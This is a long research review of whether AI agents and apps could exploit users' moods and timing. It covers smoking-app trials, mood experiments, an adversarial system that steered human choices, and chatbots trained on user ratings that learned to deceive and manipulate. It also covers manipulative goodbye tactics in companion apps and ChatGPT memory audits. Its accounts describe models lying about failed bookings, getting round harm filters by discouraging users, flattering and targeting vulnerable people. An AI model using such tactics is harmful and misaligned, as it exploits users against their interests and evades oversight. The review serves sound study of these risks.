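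Users first train the app by recording their stress, mood, urge to smoke and situation each time they smoke, while the phone records the location. The app draws a virtual boundary around every place where they have smoked more than once. After the quit date, if someone stays inside one of these boundaries for at least five minutes, the app uses the time of day and their smoking history there to determine whether to send advice on resisting a cigarette. It repeats this check every three hours while they remain there. This support lasts for 28 days and then tapers off over two months.

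After six months, 12 of the 104 people in the app group (11.5%) had verifiably quit smoking, compared with 3 of 105 in the control group (2.9%). Quitting meant smoking no more than five cigarettes in six months and none in the past week, confirmed by a saliva test. Naughton and colleagues counted anyone with missing data as a smoker.

The odds of quitting were 4.4 times as high in the app group as in the control group. Only 15 people quit in total, so the most cautious confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 25. The difference would not have been statistically significant if one fewer person in the app group and one more in the control group had quit.

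The saliva tests create a bigger problem. Of those who said they had quit, 13 of 25 in the app group returned a usable sample, compared with 3 of 16 in the control group. If the control group had returned samples at the same rate and passed the test as often, it would have had about eight verified quitters instead of three. The control participants who didn't return a usable sample may still have been smoking, or they may have felt less loyalty to a trial that had given them only a link. By self-report alone, 24.0% of the app group and 15.2% of the control group had quit for the full period, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

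Other results weaken the case that the location-triggered advice helped. At six weeks, when the app should have been most useful, 19% of the app group and 20% of the control group said they had not smoked in the past week. The groups did not differ in urges to smoke, confidence or use of strategies to avoid lapses. Three-quarters of the app group installed Quit Sense, but only about half of the installers with usage data were still using it on their quit date, when the location-triggered advice was due to begin. The trial took place during the pandemic, when people spent less time in many of their usual smoking places.

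Naughton and colleagues designed the trial, and chose its sample size, to find out whether they could recruit smokers and follow them up. They estimate a 90% probability that the app raises the odds of quitting by at least 70%, but this estimate uses the verified quitters, so the problem with the saliva samples affects it too. The results justify a larger trial but do not establish whether the app works.

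### Separating timing from the rest of a programme

Even a large trial comparing Quit Sense with a website link could not show that the app's timing helps, because the app also has a smoking diary, daily messages, a library of advice and a display of money saved. Guan and colleagues found the same problem in many trials, where the programme group often got more prompts, feedback and features than the control group.

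Let *T* be a person's average outcome with prompts timed to their state, *R* the outcome with the same number of similar prompts at random times, and *C* the outcome with no programme. The effect of the whole programme is then

*T* − *C* = (*T* − *R*) + (*R* − *C*).

The first bracket is the benefit of timing, and the second is that of everything else in the programme. A two-group trial measures only their sum, so a programme could work well even if its timing did nothing or slightly reduced the benefit.

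The four-group walking trial allows a similar calculation for reinforcement learning. In the first month, the reinforcement learning group gained about 286 steps more than the control group. Judging by the group that got random prompts, about 77 of these steps came from receiving prompts and the other 209 from having the algorithm choose them. In the second month, the algorithm's contribution fell to about 137 steps. Adaptive choice therefore seems to have added more steps than prompting alone, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a prompt's timing from that of its content.

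Yang and colleagues list two small studies that come closer to isolating the effect of timing. A Dutch trial compared an adaptive exercise app with a version that sent reminders at random times, and found no significant difference in running and walking. In a study of 58 office workers in Qatar, people took breaks from sitting 53% of the time with context-aware messages and 20% of the time with static ones. The study did not randomise the workers, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

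Researchers can also vary two features independently in the same trial. *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* was designed to test all four combinations of adaptive or static step goals with immediate or delayed rewards. The same design could combine state-based or random timing with tailored or generic messages.

### What carries over to exploitation

The average effect of 0.15 standard deviations may understate how much harm a companion app could do by timing its offers. People in health programmes usually have to do something difficult, such as resisting a craving or exercising every day, whereas someone responding to a commercial prompt may only have to send another message or tap a "buy" button. Consistent with this, programmes in the diet studies changed small choices more reliably than weight. In the Ally+ study, better timing got more people to answer a message,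 which takes almost no effort.

For a seller, a brief effect can also be enough. A smoker who resists one cigarette but relapses the next day counts as a failure at six months, but an upgrade bought on a bad evening may still count as a sale even if the user regrets it the next morning. Small effects can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose 5% of users normally accept an offer, and better timing raises everyone's willingness to buy by 0.15 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve, about 6.7% would then accept, increasing sales by about a third.

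Health programmes have probably not made full use of timing either. About half of the physical activity programmes that Yang and colleagues reviewed used simple rules, such as sending a message when activity falls below a threshold, and only two used reinforcement learning or similar methods. A company with millions of users could test and refine its rules much further.

On the other hand, people in health trials usually want the programme to succeed. The smokers in the Quit Sense trial were willing to try to quit within two weeks, so messages about resisting cigarettes supported what they already wanted. Someone who doesn't want an upgrade has a reason to refuse it, and may become suspicious if offers keep arriving when she is upset. Health results could therefore overstate how well the same timing would work against a person's interests.

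The content of health programmes also explains some of their effect. Good advice on coping with anxiety may help whenever it arrives, while a sales offer has no such benefit. Many health trials last only a few weeks, so their results may also be partly due to novelty, which a companion app would lose after months of use.

Some of these differences suggest that health trials understate the risk, and others suggest that they overstate it. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the agent asks for. The trials are more likely to understate the risk for easy requests that users have little reason to refuse, such as staying for a few more messages. They don't show whether the risk is larger or smaller for an expensive purchase that a user would normally turn down, because no one in these trials tried to get participants to act against their own goals.

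## Experiments with influence that works against the person

To test whether a mood makes people easier to exploit, psychologists induce it in randomly assigned volunteers and then offer them a choice that could cost them money. An AI agent would be more likely to wait for the mood to occur naturally, but random assignment lets researchers separate the mood's effect from the effects of things that usually accompany it, such as being at work.

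### Sadness and money now

Lerner, Li and Weber (2013), in *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, put participants into a sad, neutral or disgusted state and offered them choices between money now and more money later. To avoid a three-month wait, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the median neutral one. If someone in a neutral mood would accept as little as $80 today instead of $100 in three months, sadness on this scale would lower that minimum to between $53 and $70. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones, so feeling bad does not by itself make people impatient.

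In another of their experiments, sadness made people want money immediately but did not make them more impatient in general. Economists describe this difference with two numbers, β and δ, which usually lie between 0 and 1. A reward *x* is worth *x* if it comes today and βδ*ᵗx* if it comes in *t* months. People with a low δ discount heavily for every extra month, while people with a low β are "present biased" and discount any delayed reward, whether it is one month away or ten. In this model, sadness seems to lower β without changing δ.

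If sadness lowers β, it should help to sell some offers and not others. Suppose an upgrade would give a user $10 worth of pleasure tonight, and the $12 charge arrives next month. Ignoring δ, she accepts if 10 is more than 12β. With a β of 0.9 the charge feels like $10.80 and she refuses, but with a β of 0.7 it feels like $8.40 and she accepts. A lower β has the opposite effect when she must pay tonight for a course that starts next month, because it makes the course less attractive. A companion app that learned from sales could end up offering free trials to sad users and prepaid courses to cheerful ones.

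Some later experiments by other researchers again found that sad people prefer smaller, immediate rewards. But in *The Differential Effects of Anger and Sadness on Intertemporal Choice*, Suo, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that primes, or cues meant to evoke an emotion, did not change people's choices when they targeted sadness and made people more willing to wait when they targeted anger. Primes may be too weak to reproduce the effect of a real low mood.

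The evidence on stress matters more here, because stress is the state that wearable sensors have been used most to detect. In *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice*, Haushofer, Cornelisse and colleagues (2013) put 142 healthy men through a stressful laboratory procedure or a control version. The men chose between earlier and later rewards either immediately or 20 minutes afterwards. The researchers had predicted more impatience immediately after stress, but they found no effect.

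A related experiment on positive mood and patience failed to replicate in the one direct attempt listed in FORRT's *Happiness and Time Preference*, an entry in an online record of replications. That attempt was part of *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), which repeated 18 experiments, each with at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect, and found a significant effect in the same direction in 11 of them. The failed replication is a reason for caution about mood experiments in general, but it is not evidence against Lerner and colleagues' sadness result, which the project did not retest.

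Moods also seem to have little effect on how much financial risk people take. In *Incidental Emotions and Financial Risk-Taking* (2026), people took about the same risks after positive, negative and control film clips. The clips had large effects on the emotions they targeted, so a weak induction can't explain this null result.

The evidence that sadness affects smoking looks stronger. In *Sadness, but Not All Negative Emotions, Heightens Addictive Substance Use*, Dorison, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed a survey of 10,685 people. Sadness predicted current smoking and relapse 20 years later, but fear, anger and shame did not. In an experiment with 425 people, sadness increased craving but disgust did not. In another, smokers who had been made sad took larger and longer puffs. These studies all come from one team, which included Lerner, but they measured smoking itself as well as what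 people said about it.

A sad evening is therefore probably a good time to sell cigarettes to the woman who has just quit smoking, but it is much less clear that an upgrade would sell better then too. An agent would also need to distinguish sadness from anger and disgust, which is probably easier to do from a user's messages than from their heartbeat.

### Arousal and misleading advertisements

Fraudsters often try to excite or frighten people before asking for money. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tested the effect of such feelings on 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Participants played a computer game in which they had to press a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it. The researchers rigged it in one of three ways:

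- Some players lost a large amount, such as $5, early in each round and then gradually won money, to the sound of clapping or a cash register.
- Others won a large amount early on and then gradually lost money, to boos and buzzers.
- The rest won or lost almost nothing, without sound effects.

After each of the eight rounds, players spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had designated as misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They then rated how strongly they believed one of its claims and how likely they were to buy the product if cost did not matter.

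On a seven-point scale, intention to buy was 0.49 points higher in the winning group (p = 0.021) and 0.50 points higher in the losing group (p = 0.019) than in the calm group. If this carries over to real purchases, an excited user may be as good a target as an upset one. Older people were keener to buy overall, but arousal didn't affect them significantly more than it affected younger people.

Belief in the advertisements did not change significantly. It seems the aroused players found the claims no more convincing but were more willing to buy. If so, correcting the false claims might not remove the effect.

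These results cover only the players who reported the intended feelings (89 of the 161 in the two arousing groups and 50 of the 70 in the calm group). The effect was weaker when Kircanski and colleagues included everyone. They take this as a sign that the arousal itself mattered, which is plausible, but selecting people by how they reacted undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. People who mark large mood changes on one seven-point scale may also mark strong intentions on the next. Those who responded to the game did not differ at baseline from those who didn't, which is somewhat reassuring.

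The experiment also had no honest advertisements for comparison, so arousal may increase interest in buying almost anything. The effect would then be less specific to fraud but more useful to an ordinary seller. Participants didn't buy anything, and their stated intentions, which ignored cost, might have changed once they saw the price.

### An adversary that learned to steer choices

Inducing a mood and then making an offer is a single attempt at influence, but a persistent agent can make many small attempts and adjust each one to how the person reacted to the last. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system they call an adversary, which does this in simple games.

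They first trained a neural network, the learner model, on data from people who had played each game without any interference. After every move, the network updates a summary of the player's history,

*xₜ* = *f*(*xₜ*₋₁, *aₜ*₋₁, *rₜ*₋₁, *oₜ*),

where *a* is the player's last action, *r* the reward for it and *o* what is now on the screen. From this summary it predicts the next action. The summary *x* corresponds to the stored history *h* in the earlier account of an agent's policy.

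In the second step, the designers froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled the rewards or the images, and it earned points when the simulated player did what the designers wanted. This training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than human volunteers could supply. In two of the three games, the learner model then followed each real player's moves and passed a summary to the adversary, which used it to choose its next action.

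| Game | People who faced the adversary | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 157 | Which square would pay on each trial | 70% chose the target square, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for one shape but not another | 139 | The order of the shapes | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, adversary trained for profit | 209 | How much to repay | Higher earnings than random repayments |
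| Trust game, adversary trained for fairness | 155 | How much to repay | A smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

The percentages in the first row are shares of all choices. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not give the target square more rewards than the other. It rewarded the target square repeatedly at the start, until the player had a habit of choosing it, and then placed the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after they left it.

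These tactics depended on how people in particular behave. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. When tested on the learner model of human players, this adversary got the model to choose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data.

In the second game, players had to press the space bar for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary had no information about how any individual was doing. It learned from the earlier data that people made more mistakes with the rare shape later in the game, so it moved more of those shapes towards the end, which increased errors by 23%. Of the three games, this one comes closest to timing by state, because the adversary exploited a predictable decline in attention without needing a detector or a memory of the person.

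In each of the trust game's ten rounds, the player received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided what share to return. For example, if a player invested 10 units, the adversary held 30, and returning a third would leave both sides with 20. The adversary trained for profit returned a large share at first, up to 75% when a player invested very little, then cut the share sharply and returned nothing in the last round. An AI companion that is kind for a month before it makes an expensive offer would follow the same pattern.

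The players had little to lose, since they received 40 cents for taking part, plus one cent for each reward in the squares game or each unit in the trust game. People may be more careful with their own money, and a ten-round game gives them little chance to become suspicious. Dezfouli and colleagues also didn't have real people play against a squares adversary without access to their history, so it isn't clear how much that history helped.

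*Position* (2025), a more recent paper on people who make decisions with AI assistance, introduces an attack based on timing as a case study of weaknesses that arise when people act in sequence. It argues that tests of such systems must take human factors into account.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

Dezfouli and colleagues set out to build an adversary. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can become manipulative when its training rewards only user satisfaction. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the training made well-rated replies more likely. The conversations fell into four environments:

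- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation such as drug use. The model learned to encourage users who would reward encouragement.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a ticket but the booking tool fails out of sight. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip.
- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
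- In political-questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Training the larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, produced the same kinds of harm.

For therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues then made most users "non-gameable", meaning these users did not reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to give them harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice.

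Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the average rating by *g* among gameable users and lowers it by *l* among the others, and that a share *p* of users are gameable. A model that can't tell the groups apart gains from encouraging everyone only if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*.

With *p* at 2%, *g* would have to be more than 49 times *l*. A model that can perfectly tell gameable users from the rest gains whenever *g* is positive, however rare gameable users are. With a detector that catches 70% of gameable users and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, *g* must be more than 14 times *l*. False alarms therefore reduce this model's gains much more than the seller's in the earlier example.

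The model recognised gameable users from background text about their character, which another AI wrote to imply either a gullible, dependent person or an independent one. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the text didn't say that these users were gullible. This is trait-based targeting, because a user was gameable for the whole conversation. The experiment did not test people who are gameable only when lonely, but if the model could detect signs of loneliness, the same calculation would apply to moments instead of people.

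### Safeguards that failed in the experiment

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used a graded harm score and one that trained the chatbot against the conversations the filter rejected. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

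In the booking-assistance experiment, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than the lie because a user who never books will not discover that the booking tool was broken.

Standard tests missed much of the problem. Models trained on gameable feedback often scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of therapy-talk users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the model much less harmful in therapy-talk, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

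The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to harmful behavior either. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private space to think before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes reasoned openly about deceiving the user for their own benefit. Someone searching this reasoning for malicious motives would mostly have found kind ones. The reasoning is hard to interpret, though, because it may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

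The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. The researchers decided in advance that gameable users would reward encouragement of drug use or violence, so the experiments can't show how many real people would. Action-advice also assumed that users would have a good experience after choosing the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The experiments still show that if such users exist and a model can recognise them, training can lead it to target them.

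All the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory tests, the researchers trained for results up to ten steps ahead, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about an agent that builds up influence over weeks. The researchers expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, which seems likely but was not tested.

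### Ratings from real users

Testing this directly on real people would mean repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage them to harm themselves. Less dangerous studies provide some evidence. Williams and colleagues cite a user study in which models trained on human ratings became better at misleading the people who checked their factual answers and code. In Han and colleagues' live test, described earlier, a chatbot trained on real users' heart reactions became less helpful and said goodbye too often.

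OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them excessively. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

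The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and thought the combination may have caused the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

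As in the simulated experiments, the usual checks failed to prevent the problem. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

This episode is good evidence that ratings from real users can push a widely used model in a harmful direction. It is much weaker evidence about targeting, because OpenAI described only the model's general behavior. A model that flatters everyone will also flatter people on their worst evenings, when flattery may do the most damage, but it hasn't necessarily learned to target those evenings.

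### Personalised persuasion

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether AI is much more persuasive when it has information about a person. If it is, that would support the fear that an agent's memory gives it power over users. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, its advantage over human opponents was not statistically significant.

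A much larger set of experiments found only a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The sample size and the range of models make this the better guide to political persuasion, at least within a single conversation.

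However, both teams personalised by traits, such as demographics and political views. They tailored what the AI said but didn't choose when it said it, since participants took part when it suited them. An agent that can't persuade a particular user more effectively by changing its wording might still do so by choosing a better time. Selling an upgrade also differs from changing a political opinion, because the user only has to be persuaded at the moment of purchase, while a changed opinion helps a campaign only if it lasts until the election.

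In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested a model in conversations about public policy, finance and health with about 10,000 people in the US, the UK and India. When instructed to manipulate, the model did so, and it could change people's beliefs and behavior. Its success varied between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well they worked, so counting them in a transcript is a poor way to measure harm. The study compared topics, countries and instructions, but did not test whether the same tactics work better on someone who is tired or upset.

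### Timing from memory remains untested

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI agent that remembered real people across sessions, used that memory to choose weak moments, and tried to get them to act against their interests. The squares game comes closest, because its adversary used a record of each player's choices to time rewards. But that record covered a single short game and contained nothing about mood. Experiments on companion apps that try to keep users from leaving do test influence at a specific moment, but the user chooses that moment by saying goodbye.

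A direct test would randomise only the timing of an offer. One group would get an honest upgrade offer at a random moment, a second when a detector flagged a low mood, and a third when the agent's history with the person suggested they were most likely to accept. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of knowing a person's current state, and comparing the last two would measure what memory adds. Researchers could ask buyers the next morning whether they still wanted the upgrade and offer a refund to those who didn't. The share who took the refund would be a rough measure of exploitation, to set alongside sales.

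Such a test would need many participants. If 5% of people accept a random offer and 6% accept one timed to a low mood, an experiment needs about 8,000 offers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If memory raises acceptance from 6% to 6.5%, detecting the increase would take about 37,000 offers in each group. A university team would struggle to recruit so many people and might not get ethical approval easily. A company could run the test as part of routine product development, though it would have less reason to ask people how they felt the next morning.

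## What deployed apps and chatbots do with users' states

Outsiders can rarely see why an app sent a message at a particular moment, so the evidence about real products varies in strength. Some practices are documented because researchers recorded them or the company confirmed them. Others are alleged by a former employee or in a lawsuit, or inferred from what a product stores and how it makes money. The best-documented case is what companion apps say when a user tries to leave.

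### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewell phrases in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets, including one from a wellness app called Flourish. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell. When users say goodbye, an app can detect that they are about to leave without using sensors or memory.

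The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, starting from a new account or conversation each time, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai, 14% for Chai and zero for Flourish.

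Across the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The paper's abstract still gives an older figure of 43%. With Flourish included, the rate was 31% of 1,200 replies.

The manipulative replies used six tactics:

- Premature exit: the app suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect: it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- Pressure to respond: it demands an answer to a question.
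- Fear of missing out: it hints at something the user will miss by leaving.
- Restraint: it describes physically stopping the user, or says she may not go.
- Ignoring the goodbye: it carries on as if the user had not sent one.

De Freitas and colleagues say it remains unclear whether these replies come from developers' instructions, from training or from a side effect of training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply there may come from a user's idea of a jealous boyfriend rather than from a company's plan to keep people online. A company that profits from longer sessions would still have little reason to fix such replies.

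### What the tactics do to people

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion chatbot, Jessie. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They received extra pay for staying but didn't know this in advance.

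In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply from a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments with the audit:

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
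| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The experiments left out the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of manipulative replies. The six tactics' shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

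All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. The most effective was the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said "before you go, I want to say one more thing". It produced the paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in messages after the goodbye. The multiple is so large because people who got a friendly farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the reply added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds.

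An extra 82 seconds per goodbye may add little to a company's total use. If conversations last 15 minutes, 12% of them include a goodbye, and every goodbye adds 82 seconds, total use would rise by about 1%. The experiments also didn't follow people afterwards, so they can't show whether people who stay longer one night talk less the next day.

Some of the extra messages were second goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of people answered politely, and some tried to reassure the chatbot. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

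The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while "one more thing" prompts the user to ask what it is. Some of the most successful tactic's effect may therefore come from ordinary turn-taking. A friendly reply with a harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might have been a fairer comparison.

### Curiosity and anger

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt right after Jessie's reply, then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect each feeling explained. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out reply worked. For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which would fit people writing a quick complaint and leaving. Guilt did not help explain the effects. Neither did enjoyment, and the tactics would be harder to call manipulative if people had stayed because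 they were having fun.

This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the experiment randomised the replies but not the feelings. Curiosity also seems to explain only a little of the effect. In a second live experiment, with 1,160 people, curiosity accounted for six or seven extra seconds, which is less than a tenth of the whole effect if that effect was about as large as in the first experiment. The questionnaire may have measured curiosity badly, or people may have had other reasons to stay, such as politeness.

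The second live experiment also varied how long people talked to Jessie before the goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need much of a relationship. This result may not hold for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Appeals to guilt did not work by making people feel guilty in a single session, but De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they might in a longer relationship.

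These experiments show that an app can influence people using only a state they announce, without hidden sensing or long memory. They don't show that a goodbye is a better moment than any other, because every participant got the reply at the same point and the experiments randomized only its wording. Testing the timing would require sending "I want to tell you something" at a random point in some conversations and at the goodbye in others, then comparing how long people stayed in total.

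### The cost to the company

People reacted badly to the needy and aggressive replies. Those who read the restraint reply rated their intention to quit at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for those who read the neutral one. They were also more willing to criticise the company in public and more likely to think it deserved to be sued. Reactions to the emotional neglect reply were nearly as bad. Some participants in the first experiment had already complained on Reddit, calling the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

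The fear-of-missing-out reply, which kept people longest, did not significantly worsen any of these measures. People recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't seem to mind much. This makes it less likely that the threat of users leaving will stop apps from manipulating them. A company that dropped only the replies that annoyed users would remove the ones that try to restrain them from leaving, but would still use the ones that make them curious.

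Participants said what they would do with an imaginary app, and nobody measured whether real users quit. The neutral reply in this experiment was also rather cold ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the manipulative replies look better by comparison.

Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to work this way. None of its 200 audited replies were manipulative, so its true rate is probably below 2%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it had no advertising or paid extras at the time of the audit. The other five apps all sold premium features, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertisements. The business model may explain the difference, but Flourish also differs in its purpose and design, and it is only one app.

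The complaint described in the first section alleges that Replika's bots push upgrades during emotional conversations. The audit can't settle this because De Freitas and colleagues recorded only what Replika says when a user leaves.

### What ChatGPT writes down

General-purpose chatbots have much less reason to keep users from leaving, but they may store more information about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the US, to find out what ChatGPT stores. The participants used their right under European data protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, which they then donated to the study. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 people.

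Only 4% of the entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed unusually worded requests, but this is unlikely to change the overall finding.

They also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. This broad category covers desires (including ordinary preferences), intentions, emotions, beliefs, knowledge, perceptions and the understanding of non-literal language. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in only 14%, or about 7% of all entries. One emotional entry begins "User has been feeling lonely at times" and adds that the person is looking for more companionship.

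ChatGPT's saved memories mostly describe what a person wants over months rather than how she feels tonight, so they are closer to traits than to states. On their own they are a poor guide to timing, but knowing that someone wants company would help an agent decide what to offer her on a bad evening.

A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as directly stated in the user's messages or paraphrased from them, and only 4% as unsupported. Some of the rest were small inferences, such as an entry that recorded a user as liking Nirvana after he asked for similar bands.

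According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store short-lived facts, or sensitive information such as health, unless the user asks it to. Yet 35% of participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories. A company's stated policy about sensitive content is therefore an unreliable guide to what its system keeps, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI uses the information to influence anyone.

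### When a state becomes a trait

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of memories without a request, almost the same share as in the smaller audit. The larger audit covered 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both audits looked for words that signal a request, so they could share the same errors. In Zaman and Hoque's own tests, ChatGPT did not always show a notice when it updated its memory.

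Although 41% of the entries were classified as containing health information, most of these recorded facts such as age or occupation that could give context to a health question. Only about 4% of all entries recorded symptoms or stigmatised conditions such as addiction.

Zaman and Hoque's figures don't really support their argument that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic details. They rated 3.6% of the material as high or extreme risk in both conversations and memories. Symptoms fell from 16% of health disclosures in the conversations to 4% in the memories. ChatGPT seems to have dropped temporary complaints and kept background facts, much as in the smaller audit.

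The evidence is stronger on what happens to the temporary complaints that the system does keep. It can turn a question about a cough into a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The same could happen with moods. If a user says in March that she feels lonely and the note has no date, an agent that reads it in June will treat a passing state as part of her character. It would then be less accurate about when to approach her, and it might treat her as lonely long after she had recovered.

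### Memory, unprompted messages and advertising now

Both audits cover ChatGPT's saved memories, a system OpenAI has since largely replaced. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations. Some version of it has run since April 2025. The process doesn't rely on requests to remember things, so who started each entry matters less than it did.

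The new system also updates its notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July changes after the trip to say that she went. This fixes the problem of the undated note and makes the assistant more useful, but it would also give an agent better information for deciding when to act. An updated entry could record that a woman is on her fourth day of quitting smoking, where an older one might record only that she is quitting.

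OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and keeps its information current. Its published examples involve camera equipment, vegetarian meals and travel, and none involves moods. These tests would not show whether ChatGPT behaves differently when a user is upset.

ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and tell it which topics to bring up and when. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can also see which stored information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. But the summary covers only the highlights, and users can't tell from this information why a suggestion came on a particular evening.

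ChatGPT's memory settings also include an option for suggestions in Pulse, a feature that prepares updates for users without waiting for a question. An assistant with dated memories, unprompted messages and something to sell would have everything that state-dependent targeting requires. The evidence here shows the first two in ChatGPT, and advertising or paid upgrades in companion apps. Nobody has documented a company combining all three to reach people at weak moments, so the claim that one has done so is an inference.

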